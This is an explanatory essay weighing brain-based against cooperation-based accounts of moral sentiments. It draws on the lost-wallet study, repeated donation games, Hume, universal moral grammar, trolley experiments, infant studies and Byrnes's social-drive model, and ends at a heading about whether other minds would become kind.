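# Whether moral sentiments come from the human brain or from cooperation between agents

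## What the question asks

People feel guilt when they cheat, resentment when someone cheats them, and sympathy for strangers in trouble. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long disagreed about where these feelings come from. Brain-based views trace them to mechanisms particular to the human mind. Cooperation-based views treat morality as a stable solution to the problem of living among agents who want different things. For many purposes the choice between these views makes little difference for humans, who have those mechanisms and also face that problem, but it matters a good deal for nonhuman agents, which might face the same problem with quite different minds.

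A woman finds a wallet on an empty street and returns it, though she could have kept the cash without anyone knowing. One explanation is that she pictured the owner's worry, or would have felt like a thief if she had kept it. Another is that in her society, people who prove trustworthy with other people's property get work, credit and friends, and people who slip up once may lose them. A habit of honesty can therefore benefit someone over a lifetime, even though she gave up the cash this time. Both explanations can be true.

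*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) provides good field evidence on moral feelings. Research assistants took 17,303 "lost" wallets to banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 40 countries. They handed each one to an employee at the counter, said they had found it on the street, and left. Every wallet was a transparent card case with the owner's email address visible. Some held the equivalent of $13.45 and others held no money. Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and the rate there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15. Security cameras and onlookers explained little of these results.

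Two further results suggest why people returned the wallets. Wallets that also held a key, which is useful to the owner and worthless to the finder, came back 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key. In surveys, people said that failing to return a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. Unlike the woman on the empty street, though, the employees received the wallet at work from a stranger who could have come back to ask about it. Reporting rates also ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and national income explained only part of the variation. *Randomized studies in China*, a follow-up from 2025, concludes that research on civic honesty has to take local norms into account. A feeling common to all humans would not produce that much variation by itself, so local arrangements probably account for some of it.

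### The terms

A moral sentiment is a feeling that moves a person to judge or act morally. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, counts gratitude and esteem among the emotions of praise, and anger, resentment, guilt and shame among the emotions of blame. David Hume used the phrase more narrowly, for the approval or disapproval that a spectator feels on contemplating someone's character, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains. Prinz adds a condition that is useful when thinking about unfamiliar agents. A moral attitude towards an act requires both anger, or something like it, when others do the act and guilt or shame at doing it oneself. An agent that punished cheats but felt nothing about its own cheating would meet only the first requirement.

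A module is a part of the mind specialised for one kind of task, largely innate and fairly independent of the rest. Researchers disagree about what "innate" means. Prinz calls a psychological trait innate if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait, rather than mechanisms that evolved for something else or for nothing in particular. Some researchers propose a moral faculty, an innate capacity dedicated to moral judgement as the language faculty is to grammar. Prinz thinks morality is a by-product of other capacities.

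An innate drive is simpler than a moral module. It makes a brain find something, such as sweetness or pain, rewarding or unpleasant in itself before any learning. It produces wants, not the judgements that a moral module would produce. A brain-based view needs only one of the two. Perhaps humans have no moral module, and a built-in dislike of other people's distress plus ordinary learning is enough to produce moral sentiments.

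Cooperation-based accounts rely on the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing what they do while everyone else keeps to the pattern. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, though driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did it. The pattern can hold without anyone having feelings about left or right.

### How, why and for whom

People who debate the origin of morality often conflate three questions: how moral motivation works inside a person, why people have it, and whether another kind of agent would have it too.

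Biologists call an answer to the "how" question a proximate explanation and an answer to the "why" question an ultimate one. The proximate explanation for eating sugar is that people enjoy its sweet taste. The ultimate explanation is that sweetness indicated energy-rich food, so ancestors who liked it left more descendants. Both explanations can be true, and a person can want sugar without thinking about descendants.

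Likewise, evidence that honest people prosper does not show that they are honest in order to prosper, and a complete map of the brain activity behind guilt would not show what guilt is for. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) combines the two kinds of explanation. In this theory, people compete to be chosen as partners in joint ventures, those who share fairly get chosen, and a genuine moral sense evolved because it helped people win that competition. If the theory is right, brain-based explanations are correct about the mechanism of moral sentiments in humans, and cooperation-based explanations are correct about their function.

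The two kinds of explanation are compatible for humans but not for other agents. An ultimate explanation identifies the problem a trait solves, but not how many other solutions exist. Birds, bats and insects all fly on wings, though the wings are built very differently, because anything that flies has to deal with the same air. The human sweet tooth, by contrast, is a trait of animals whose ancestors ate a certain diet. A machine also needs energy, but it has no use for a taste for sugar. Cooperation-based explanations predict that morality is like flight, and brain-based ones that it is like the sweet tooth.

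The answer could also be mixed, with moral conduct being like flight and moral feeling like the sweet tooth. Baumard and his co-authors grant that people could in principle do well as partners through self-serving calculation alone, as they say intelligent sociopaths tend to do. Intrinsic motivation is wanting something for its own sake, while instrumental motivation is wanting it for what it brings. A purely instrumental agent would act like the woman on the street whenever good behaviour benefited it, but it would not return the wallet on the empty street.

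### The donation game

How far cooperation can pay for itself is partly a matter of arithmetic, and a very small model covers the main points. In the donation game each of two players decides whether to pay a cost *c* so that the other receives a larger benefit *b*. Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 1. One player's payoffs are then:

| | The other gives | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 2 | −1 |
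| **Refuse** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing leaves a player better off by 1, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once, mutual refusal is therefore the only equilibrium, and each gets 0 when both could have had 2.

Repetition changes this. Suppose the two players have a chance *δ* of meeting again after each round, and both follow Grim Trigger, a rule under which a player gives until the other refuses and then never gives again. A player who keeps giving earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *δ*). A player who refuses gets 3 immediately and nothing afterwards. Giving is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3, or *δ* ≥ 1/3. For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, the threshold is *c*/*b*, which *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) describes as the classical condition for cooperation between repeated partners. The players can meet this condition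 without caring about each other, as long as they expect to meet again often enough.

Under Grim Trigger, one slip ends cooperation for good. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied artificial agents that learn from their own rewards and sometimes try an action at random. The same *c*/*b* threshold appeared, now as the weight an agent must put on future rewards, but some random experimenting could still make the rule unstable. A more forgiving rule held up better. A player gives if both players gave or both refused last time, and refuses otherwise, so a pair can recover from a mistake. Its threshold is higher, at *c*/(*b* − *c*), which with these numbers is one half instead of one third.

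Repeated play can support cooperation, but it can also support almost any other behavior, which makes it hard to derive morality from it. According to the folk theorem, a group of related results, any pattern of play that leaves each player better off than mutual refusal can be an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* lists the conditions: players care enough about the future, know enough about one another's past conduct, and do not know when the game will end. The last condition matters because players have nothing to lose by refusing in a known final round, so the threat of withdrawal loses its force in the round before, and then in each earlier round.

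Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that the equilibria of the repeated donation game include never giving and alternating between giving and refusing. Some equilibria are lopsided. For example, one player might give every round and the other every second round, with both stopping for good if either misses a turn. If giving takes 1 unit from the giver (*c* = 1) and adds 3 to the recipient (*b* = 3), the first player averages 0.5 units per round and the second 2.5. Both do better than the 0 they would get if neither gave, and the arrangement is stable once the chance of another meeting passes about 0.77. Most people would call it unfair, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it less than equal giving.

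Equilibrium selection is the problem of how a group settles on one of many possible equilibria. The economist Ken Binmore holds that fairness norms exist to solve it. Blind processes also select equilibria, as in the simulations in Nowak (2026), *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, where players copied more successful players and occasionally tried a new strategy at random. The same donation games mostly stayed at low payoffs in populations of 100 with rare experimentation, but reached full cooperation in populations of 1,000 with more experimentation. The claim that cooperation is an equilibrium is therefore much weaker than a prediction that agents will cooperate.

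### Dividing the gains

Lopsided deals raise the question of who gets what. Suppose two parties can produce 100 units together if they agree on how to divide them. Each party's outside option is what it gets if they fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that they should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. He proved that only this rule meets all four of these conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats parties in identical positions the same, it does not depend on the scale each party's payoff is measured on, and its result does not change when options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

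With outside options of 0 and 20, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first party 40 and the second 60. Each gains 40, and the product of their gains is 1,600. An even split would mean gains of 50 and 30, with a product of 1,500. When payoffs are simply units to share out, as here, the solution gives each side its outside option plus half of what remains.

The rule also picks one of the many outcomes that the folk theorem allows. In the donation game both outside options are 0, so steady mutual giving yields a product of 2 × 2 = 4, against 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 for the lopsided arrangement. The Nash solution agrees with ordinary fairness here, but it may not in the division of 100 units, where the second party gets more only because it has a better outside option. The formula gives the same result whether that option came from hard work, luck or an earlier theft. Another possible rule, dividing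 the surplus in proportion to outside options, would give the second party all 100 units. Nash's conditions are reasonable, but that does not establish whether human feelings about fairness follow them.

### Hume's two kinds of virtue

An early form of the dispute appears in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which divides the virtues into natural ones, such as kindness, and artificial ones, such as justice, by which Hume mainly means respect for property. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume argues that a natural feeling prompts each act of kindness, and that each act does some good by itself. A single act of justice, however, may do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one, and only the general scheme benefits everyone.

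In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume argues that justice has no natural motive by asking why anyone should repay a loan. If the motive were concern for one's reputation, honesty would stop wherever that concern stopped. If it were the public interest, a secret loan would carry no obligation, since the public would have no stake in it, yet no moralist thinks the duty lapses. Kindness to the lender would not explain repaying an enemy or a miser. Hume concludes that the sense of justice arises from education and human conventions. He adds that the rules of justice are artificial but not arbitrary.

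In Hume's *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, the conventions of justice arise from selfishness and limited generosity, together with goods that are scarce and easy to take. If people were kind enough or goods plentiful enough, nobody would need justice. None of these conditions is peculiar to human brains, so on this point Hume belongs with the cooperation-based accounts. But he also says that people admire justice even in distant countries, where they have nothing to gain, because of sympathy, the tendency of one person's feelings to pass to another. On this account, the moral sentiment that develops around the rules of property requires sympathy as well as self-interest. Self-interest alone is enough to establish the rules, so agents with interests but no sympathy could presumably still arrive at them.

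## The case for a dedicated moral faculty

Hume explained moral approval by sympathy and self-interest, neither of which is specific to morality. Since the 1990s, the legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser have argued that humans also have a capacity that is. Their theory, universal moral grammar, holds that people are born with principles for sorting acts into the forbidden, the permitted and the obligatory, and that they use these principles without being able to state them. If the theory is right, an agent without these principles could face the same problems of living with others and still not judge as humans do.

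### The analogy with language

English speakers accept "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" and reject "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", though very few could say why and nobody taught them the rule. Hauser, Young and Cushman use this example in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* to introduce the linguist Noam Chomsky's view of grammar. On that view, children can learn a language from patchy evidence because they start out with principles that exclude most conceivable languages. The principles leave some options open, such as whether the word for "with" comes before or after the noun, and children learn these from the speech around them.

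The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that the sense of justice might rest on principles that people cannot put into words. Hauser and colleagues develop this into the hypothesis that all humans start with the same moral principles and each culture sets the exceptions. Every society restricts killing, but societies differ over when to excuse it and who may do it. Some customs have required a husband to kill an adulterous wife, while others have required her own relatives to do it.

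Prinz doubts that this hypothesis has much content. "Avoid harm except where harm is acceptable" fits any society, and it would still be true if any other verb replaced "harm". The hypothesis has content only if someone can list the possible exceptions in advance, as linguists try to do for word order. Hauser and his co-authors treat the existence of such settings as an open question.

The main argument for an innate grammar is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that children know rules that the speech they have heard is not enough to single out from the alternatives, so something inborn must have narrowed the choice. Dwyer built a moral version. Children as young as about three treat hitting someone differently from breaking a school rule. They say that talking out of turn would be fine if the teacher had no rule against it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Parents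 punish both kinds of offence without explaining the distinction, and they raise children in very different ways, yet children in many countries seem to draw it.

Prinz replies that parents teach the distinction without explaining it. They tend to respond with force and talk of rights when a child hurts someone, and with reasons about social order when a child breaks a convention. Researchers have observed this among parents of three-year-olds, and have found similar evidence in Japan and India. Other children teach it too, by laughing at a classmate who comes to school in pyjamas but getting angry at one who starts fights. And a child who has learned not to hurt people can conclude that axe murder is wrong without any inborn knowledge. Dwyer's argument works only if children apply a moral rule they could not have learned, and Prinz knows of none.

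The distinction may also be less tidy than Dwyer assumed. Kelly and Stich (2008) argue in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* that a growing body of evidence goes against it. Some people think it is morally wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, though nobody gets hurt, and some Jews regard dietary laws as binding only because God commanded them.

In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, a reply to critics, Hauser, Young and Cushman point out that nobody had systematically compared how people acquire a first and a second moral system, as linguists have done for languages. That comparison would be a good test of the claim that children's moral judgments go beyond what they have learned. Without it, the claim is mostly conjecture, though the equivalent claim about grammar is plausible.

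### A trolley pair, step by step

Adults' judgements about invented dilemmas give the theory better support. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Frank can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either act would kill one person and save five. In an early experiment with 40 people, presented in Mikhail (2023), participants judged turning the trolley permissible in about 95% of answers and the push permissible in 10%. They found their own answers puzzling, and one called the reaction intuitive and "not logically justifiable".

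Hauser's team then put similar cases on a website. The first data set covered about 5,000 people, most of them from English-speaking countries, and the researchers counted only the first dilemma each person saw. Denise's act was judged permissible by 89% of respondents, and Frank's by 11%. Of those who judged the two cases differently, only 30% could name a factual difference between them and say that it mattered.

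These two cases differ in too many ways. Frank touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise diverts an existing one. Two further cases remove those differences. Ned and Oscar each stand beside a switch that would send the trolley onto a loop of side track. A heavy man stands on Ned's loop, and his body would slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. On Oscar's loop, a heavy object would slow the trolley, and a man happens to be standing in front of it.

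Mikhail's version of moral grammar separates the cases by a rapid and unconscious analysis:

1. **Put the events in order.** Ned throws the switch, the trolley enters the loop, it hits the man, it slows, and the five escape. In Oscar's case the trolley hits the man and then the object before it slows.
2. **Work out the causes.** The collision kills the man in both cases. What slows the trolley is the man's body in Ned's case and the object in Oscar's.
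3. **Mark the effects as good or bad.** The man's death is bad and the escape of the five is good.
4. **Infer the intention.** Neither story mentions what the person at the switch has in mind. By default, the observer assumes that he wants the good effect, and therefore also whatever brings it about. Ned needs the trolley to hit the man. Oscar does not, and if the man walked away his plan would work better.
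5. **Apply the principles.** One principle forbids harming a person as a means to an end. Another, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, allows an act with a harmful side effect if the good is large enough and no less harmful way exists. Ned's act comes out as forbidden and Oscar's as permitted.

As predicted, more people judged Oscar's act permissible (72%) than Ned's (55%). The difference appeared in every group large enough to test, including men and women, Catholics and Protestants, and people without a religion. Only 13% gave an adequate reason for the difference.

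Still, the gap is 17 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank, and a majority judged Ned's action permissible. So the difference between means and side effect seems to matter, but as one consideration among several rather than as the flat prohibition in step 5. Other features of Frank's case, perhaps including the shove itself, probably matter more.

A later experiment by the same team, with about 300 people, tested three principles separately. People judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, intended harm worse than foreseen harm, and harm with physical contact worse than harm without it. These patterns held in 17 of 18 pairs of dilemmas. When the researchers asked for reasons, 80% of people identified the difference between action and omission and 60% identified contact, but only 30% identified intention. These results suggest that only the intention principle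 is much like a rule of grammar that speakers follow but cannot state.

The order of the steps is also a problem. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen, in *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect*, found that preschool children say a person caused a foreseen side effect "on purpose" when the effect is bad, but not when it is good. Children's moral evaluations therefore affect what they count as intended, as well as the reverse. Mikhail's analysis can explain part of this, because it marks effects as good or bad before it infers intention. But if every bad side effect counted as intended, the analysis would classify Oscar's act as forbidden too. The theory therefore needs a narrower idea of intention than what children mean by "on purpose".

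In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had engaged in research misconduct in federally funded work on monkeys, including fabricating data in a 2002 paper on rule learning by cotton-top tamarins. The journal has retracted the paper. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct. These findings give reason to discount his laboratory's results on the beginnings of morality in monkeys until others have replicated them. They do not concern the web surveys of human judgement or the work of Mikhail and Dwyer, and a separate team, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), found the same ranking of switch, loop and footbridge cases across 42 countries.

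### How much is special to morality

Prinz and the philosopher Ron Mallon read this proposal roughly as a claim that humans have a moral module. Hauser and colleagues answered that most of the machinery is general, and that only the part that combines its results into a verdict is special to morality. In their account, general systems work out who did what, what caused what and what someone intended, and people also use these systems to follow a film or a football match. The moral faculty needs these systems, but they are not part of it, just as ears are necessary for hearing speech but are not part of the language faculty.

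Even the specifically moral part may be small. Cushman and his two co-authors say they cannot yet tell whether the principles about action, intention and contact belong to the moral faculty or to the general systems that supply it. If the principles are general, they should also influence non-moral judgements. Cushman later reviewed the explanations of double effect in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2014), and reports that, on most of them, it is an accidental by-product of the way the mind works. Double effect, the best candidate for a hidden moral principle, may therefore not be specifically moral.

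The theory also has strong and weak versions, which differ over emotion. In the strong version, the verdict comes first and feelings follow from it, so a person without emotions would still judge normally. Hauser's own work counts against this, since patients with damage to an emotion-related brain area judged some hard dilemmas differently from people without it. The weak version requires only that some analysis come before the feeling. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe the reasoning that a mind must represent agents, intentions and causes before it has anything to react to. That seems right, but it proves little about a moral faculty, because other emotions also require prior analysis. People must recognise a snake before they can fear it, for example.

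### Looking for morality in the brain

If the mind has separate machinery for moral verdicts, brain scans might show where it is. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) began the modern search with *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. They scanned two groups of nine people who worked through 60 dilemmas. Some involved close-up harm, like pushing the man off the footbridge, some involved harm at a distance, like throwing the switch, and some were not moral at all, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Close-up harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion and social thinking, and less in areas associated with working memory. In most of these areas, though, distant harm produced much the same activity as the non-moral dilemmas, so the differences reflected a kind of situation rather than morality in general.

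A 2002 study compared pictures of assaults and abandoned children with unpleasant pictures that had no moral content, such as wounds and dangerous animals. The moral pictures produced more activity in parts of the frontal lobes. Prinz points out that these areas are involved in many kinds of social thinking, and that a picture of a child is more likely to prompt social thoughts than a picture of a wound.

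Larger studies have mostly supported Prinz. *Parsing the Neural Correlates of Moral Cognition* (Bzdok, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) pooled 247 experiments, with 1,790 participants, on moral decisions, empathy, and the understanding of other people's thoughts. The brain areas active in moral decisions overlapped more with those for understanding thoughts than with those for empathy, and the paper concluded that the network is probably not dedicated to morality. *Moral Foundations Elicit Shared and Dissociable Cortical Activation* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports brain scans of 64 people as they judged breaches of moral rules and of conventions. Judging moral breaches again activated areas involved in understanding other minds. Different kinds of moral breach produced distinguishable patterns of activity, but these were spread across the cortex.

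No known brain region is specific to morality. This agrees with what Hauser and his co-authors say about the general systems. It does not refute the rest of their view, because a small operation that combines information need not have its own region of cortex, but the search has not produced any evidence for such an operation either.

### Morality from emotion and general learning

Prinz argues that humans have no dedicated moral faculty and that morality puts capacities that evolved for other purposes to a new use. He compares it to a flea circus in which fleas appear to play catch. Fleas did not evolve to play ball, but the trainer has coated the ball with a chemical they dislike, so each flea knocks it away.

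On Prinz's account, people find the distress of others unpleasant, perhaps because a scream is a sign of danger, and they grow attached to their companions. Parents everywhere punish children, which teaches them to feel bad about certain acts. Once children also get angry at others for those acts, they meet Prinz's condition for having a moral attitude. Disgust can become moral in a similar way. It starts with rotting meat and bodily fluids, and a society can extend it to sexual or dietary practices that it wants to discourage.

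Prinz cites a hypnosis experiment as evidence that emotion drives judgement. Psychologists hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word such as "often". These people then condemned characters more harshly when the word appeared in a story, including characters whom other readers described favourably. Landy and Goodwin (2015) weakened this line of evidence in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, which pooled the experiments on disgust unrelated to the act being judged and found a small average effect that may disappear after correction for unpublished results.

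Prinz's argument about universal rules is stronger. Nearly all societies have fire, clothing and weapons, and no one thinks these are innate. People everywhere have similar problems and similar minds, so they often find the same solutions. Rules against harm could arise in this way, because a society without any would collapse. These rules also have enormous exceptions. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy used to become a man by beheading an innocent person from another village. Most people avoid sex with close relatives, but in one cross-cultural sample, only 44% of societies had explicit taboos on incest within the immediate family. People may not need a rule against something they are already averse to, and turning that aversion into a moral matter takes teaching.

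Hauser and his co-authors reply that Prinz has brought the moral faculty back under another name. Prinz says that a moral sentiment disposes a person to feel guilt or anger at certain acts. But something must sort the acts before the feeling can attach to them, and they say this sorter is what they mean by the faculty. They are right that Prinz needs a sorter, but that doesn't show that people are born with one, which is the point in dispute.

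The Ned and Oscar cases are the best test, because parents do not discipline children over the difference between a means and a side effect. If people acquire this distinction by general learning, they must be able to learn a lot that nobody points out to them. Railton (2017) defends a view of this sort, on which people build detailed models of how others act and what their acts are worth, and trolley intuitions draw on those models. Railton's evidence on trolleys is informal polling of students, so this explanation is possible but not yet established. Neither side has shown how people come to make the distinction.

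### Infants and helpers

Infants should be informative because they have had little time to learn. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed them a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. One character then pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

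*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposes a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, and infants may just have liked whichever character appeared with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against a social cue, which was whether the climber looked towards the top as if it wanted to get there. Infants' preference for helpers depended on the climber's gaze.

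The larger problem is that other researchers have had trouble finding the preference at all. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a later, much larger test by ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories. The analysis included 567 infants from 37 laboratories, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an eyeless object, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

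Some evidence still supports a dedicated moral faculty. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants over video calls with a different puppet show, in which one character returned a lost ball and another took it away. Infants looked more at the character that returned it, but this preference became unreliable or vanished when a character acted inconsistently just one time in five. The researchers also note that pooled estimates across many studies still favour a preference for helpful characters.

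The hill experiment should therefore no longer carry much weight as evidence about infants in their first year. Even if infants do prefer helpers in other settings, preferring helpers is very different from judging that hindering is wrong. An infant that reaches for a helpful puppet may just be choosing good company. The theory of partner choice, in which people compete to be chosen as cooperative partners, would explain that at least as well as a moral grammar would.

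### A mechanism for acquiring norms

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich take a position between Prinz and the moral grammarians. They think humans are born with the ability to learn norms but not with the norms themselves, just as starlings are born able to learn songs but don't know any. By norms, they mean rules that people follow independently of any law and that others enforce with anger and blame.

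As Kelly and Stich describe the theory, people have two innate mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism identifies which behaviour attracts punishment and infers the rule behind it. An execution mechanism stores the rules, detects violations, and produces motives to obey and to punish. Both motives are intrinsic, which would explain why someone returns a lost wallet when nobody is watching. The rules can cover almost anything, from burial rites to what members of a particular caste may eat.

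Several findings support the theory that people have a mechanism for absorbing local rules. All known societies have norms, normal children know some of their society's norms by the age of three to five, and many of the differences between societies are in place by the age of nine. The theory also leads us to expect variation such as the differences between countries in the lost-wallet experiment, whereas a theory of fixed principles has to explain these as different settings of those principles.

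Prinz's reply applies to most of these facts. Parents who punish and children who can learn are also found everywhere, so general learning could produce norms on the same schedule. Sripada and Stich have a better argument in people's motivation to follow and enforce norms. General learning explains why a child avoids acts that lead to punishment, but it less easily explains why adults keep a rule when no punishment is possible and punish strangers at a loss to themselves. Prinz would answer that conditioned guilt and anger persist after the punishments have stopped. The two accounts then predict much the same human behaviour and differ mainly over whether the mechanisms behind it evolved specifically for handling norms.

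### An agent without the faculty

Suppose an agent with no moral faculty grew up among people and was as intelligent as they are. If universal moral grammar is correct, the agent would be something like a dog that hears as much speech as a baby and never learns to talk. Unlike the dog, it could memorise the rules that people state, but people cannot state all the rules they use. The agent should therefore do well on familiar cases and go wrong on new ones, and it would have no reason to distinguish Ned from Oscar unless someone pointed out the difference. It could still keep bargains that benefit it, because the benefits of repeated cooperation do not depend on a moral grammar.

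A moral grammar produces only judgments about acts. An agent that had one could know that an act is forbidden and still have no wish to avoid it, so the faculty alone would not make the agent good.

The other two accounts imply different dangers. On the first, an agent without the norm mechanism would obey local rules only when doing so benefited it, while an agent with the mechanism would come to care about the rules of any community it joined, including one of headhunters. On Prinz's view, an agent without guilt, anger or sympathy could not form moral attitudes, however many rules it had learned, but one with suitable emotions and ordinary learning could acquire human morality from a human upbringing.

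Charles Darwin expected something in between. The title of Mikhail's *Any Animal Whatever* comes from Darwin's claim that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became intelligent enough. Darwin added that the conscience need not be like a human one. If people lived like hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

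A learner without the faculty could in principle refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus by sorting new cases as people do after no more moral instruction than a child receives. The limit on instruction is essential because a learner that had studied millions of adult judgements could reproduce the pattern even if children need an inborn grammar to acquire it.

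## The case that kindness depends on drives particular to humans

Another brain-based view holds that human brains make other people's welfare and approval rewarding in themselves, and that ordinary learning builds morality on those rewards without any moral module. If the drives behind these rewards are particular to humans, or to mammals, an agent without them could fully understand morality without being motivated by it.

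The idea goes back to the eighteenth century. Hume compared the way feelings spread between people to the way motion passes between equally taut strings. Adam Smith thought sympathy took more imagination. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argues that we feel for others by picturing ourselves in their place, which is why we can blush for someone too shameless to blush. He adds that people by nature want to please others and dislike offending them. Sympathy and the desire for approval are also the two main parts of a modern theory of how the brain produces kindness.

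### How a brain could reward kindness

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The genes specify how the steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces rewards and punishments, such as pleasure at eating when hungry. The circuits that produce them are the innate drives. Through the learning system, people come to want whatever reliably leads to the rewards.

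Genes can specify a reward for sweetness because the tongue has receptors for sugar, but no receptor detects that a friend is unhappy. People know this only through learned concepts, which exist in the cortex as patterns of activity without labels that the steering system could use to identify them. A drive towards kindness therefore requires some way for the steering system to respond to the right patterns.

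Byrnes begins with crude detectors in the brainstem. Some react to things that scuttle like spiders, and others react to faces, voices and the way people walk. The detectors for people switch on a signal that means, roughly, "another person". Through learning, thoughts come to trigger these reactions too. Someone who is afraid of spiders gets nervous on hearing that there is one behind the sofa, because part of the brain has learned which thoughts go with the reaction. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend comes to switch on the other-person signal.

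When the signal comes on, Byrnes suggests, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment is probably about the other person. Suppose Zoe walks in looking tense. Seeing her activates the idea of stress, which triggers a predictor that learned to recognise stress from the observer's own experience of it. The steering system now has signals for "stress" and "another person" at the same time, which is enough to register that somebody else is stressed, even without information about who Zoe is or what is bothering her.

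The steering system then converts the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure into a reward or punishment for the observer. The result depends on whether the observer regards the person as a friend or an enemy, and on how strongly the encounter arouses the observer, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. As a rough formula:

reward = the other's pleasure × friendliness × arousal

If a friend's pain counts as −2, friendliness as +1 and arousal as 1, the observer gets −2, which is compassion. If the sufferer is an enemy, friendliness is −1 and the observer gets +2, which is spite.

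Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, sorts these rewards into four kinds, depending on who the other person is and what that person is thinking about:

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval reward: wanting friends to think well of one |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick fights |

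Approval reward does not require a separate brain circuit. People are especially alert to someone's feelings when that person makes eye contact or calls out to them, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about them. So when people sense that someone is pleased, that person is often pleased with them, and they learn to seek this approval.

### From rewards to morals

Sympathy reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but it also gives them a reason to ignore it. A person who finds a friend's distress unpleasant can help, look away, or decide that the friend is fine. If the sufferer is a stranger, the person can also start to see them as an enemy or as less than human. Byrnes asks why people ever keep paying attention to someone in pain. Part of his answer is approval reward, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate and know that others admire compassion.

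Approval reward would also explain pride and the habit of following norms. Thoughts can trigger the reward, so people can get a little of it by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day. The reward could also explain why the woman on the empty street returns the wallet. She knows nobody will find out, but the thought of keeping it still makes her imagine other people's disapproval, just as someone sitting on a sealed box may stay anxious about the spider inside. Sripada and Stich proposed a special mechanism for absorbing norms, but on Byrnes's account, a general drive for approval could explain much of how people absorb them.

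Punishing others is harder to explain. Criticising a cheat may win approval from friends who value honesty, but only if people already take such criticism as a sign of good values. When a reader raised this objection, Byrnes answered that ordinary anger comes first. If Beth's choices make Alice's life worse, Alice begins to treat her as an enemy. Onlookers learn that people get angry at things they oppose, so anger at cheats becomes a way to show that one opposes cheating. If this is right, the same mechanism could produce both anger at others' offences and something like shame at one's own, which are the two parts of a moral attitude in Prinz's sense.

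The theory leaves the content of morality fairly open, since people come to value what the people they admire value, whether that is honesty or a style of clothing. It therefore explains why people care about norms better than it explains why so many societies have norms of fairness and honesty in particular.

The proposed circuit is also largely a conjecture. Byrnes is confident about the two systems and the crude detectors, but calls the social circuits speculative and probably oversimplified. Nobody has identified the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. Rats will free trapped companions they are friendly with, but as Byrnes says, they might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The general claim that mammals have innate social drives has much stronger support, since mice have particular hormones and groups of cells that make them care for their young. The proposed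 circuit shows how a drive towards kindness could work, but it is not evidence that human brains contain such a circuit.

### Would other minds become kind?

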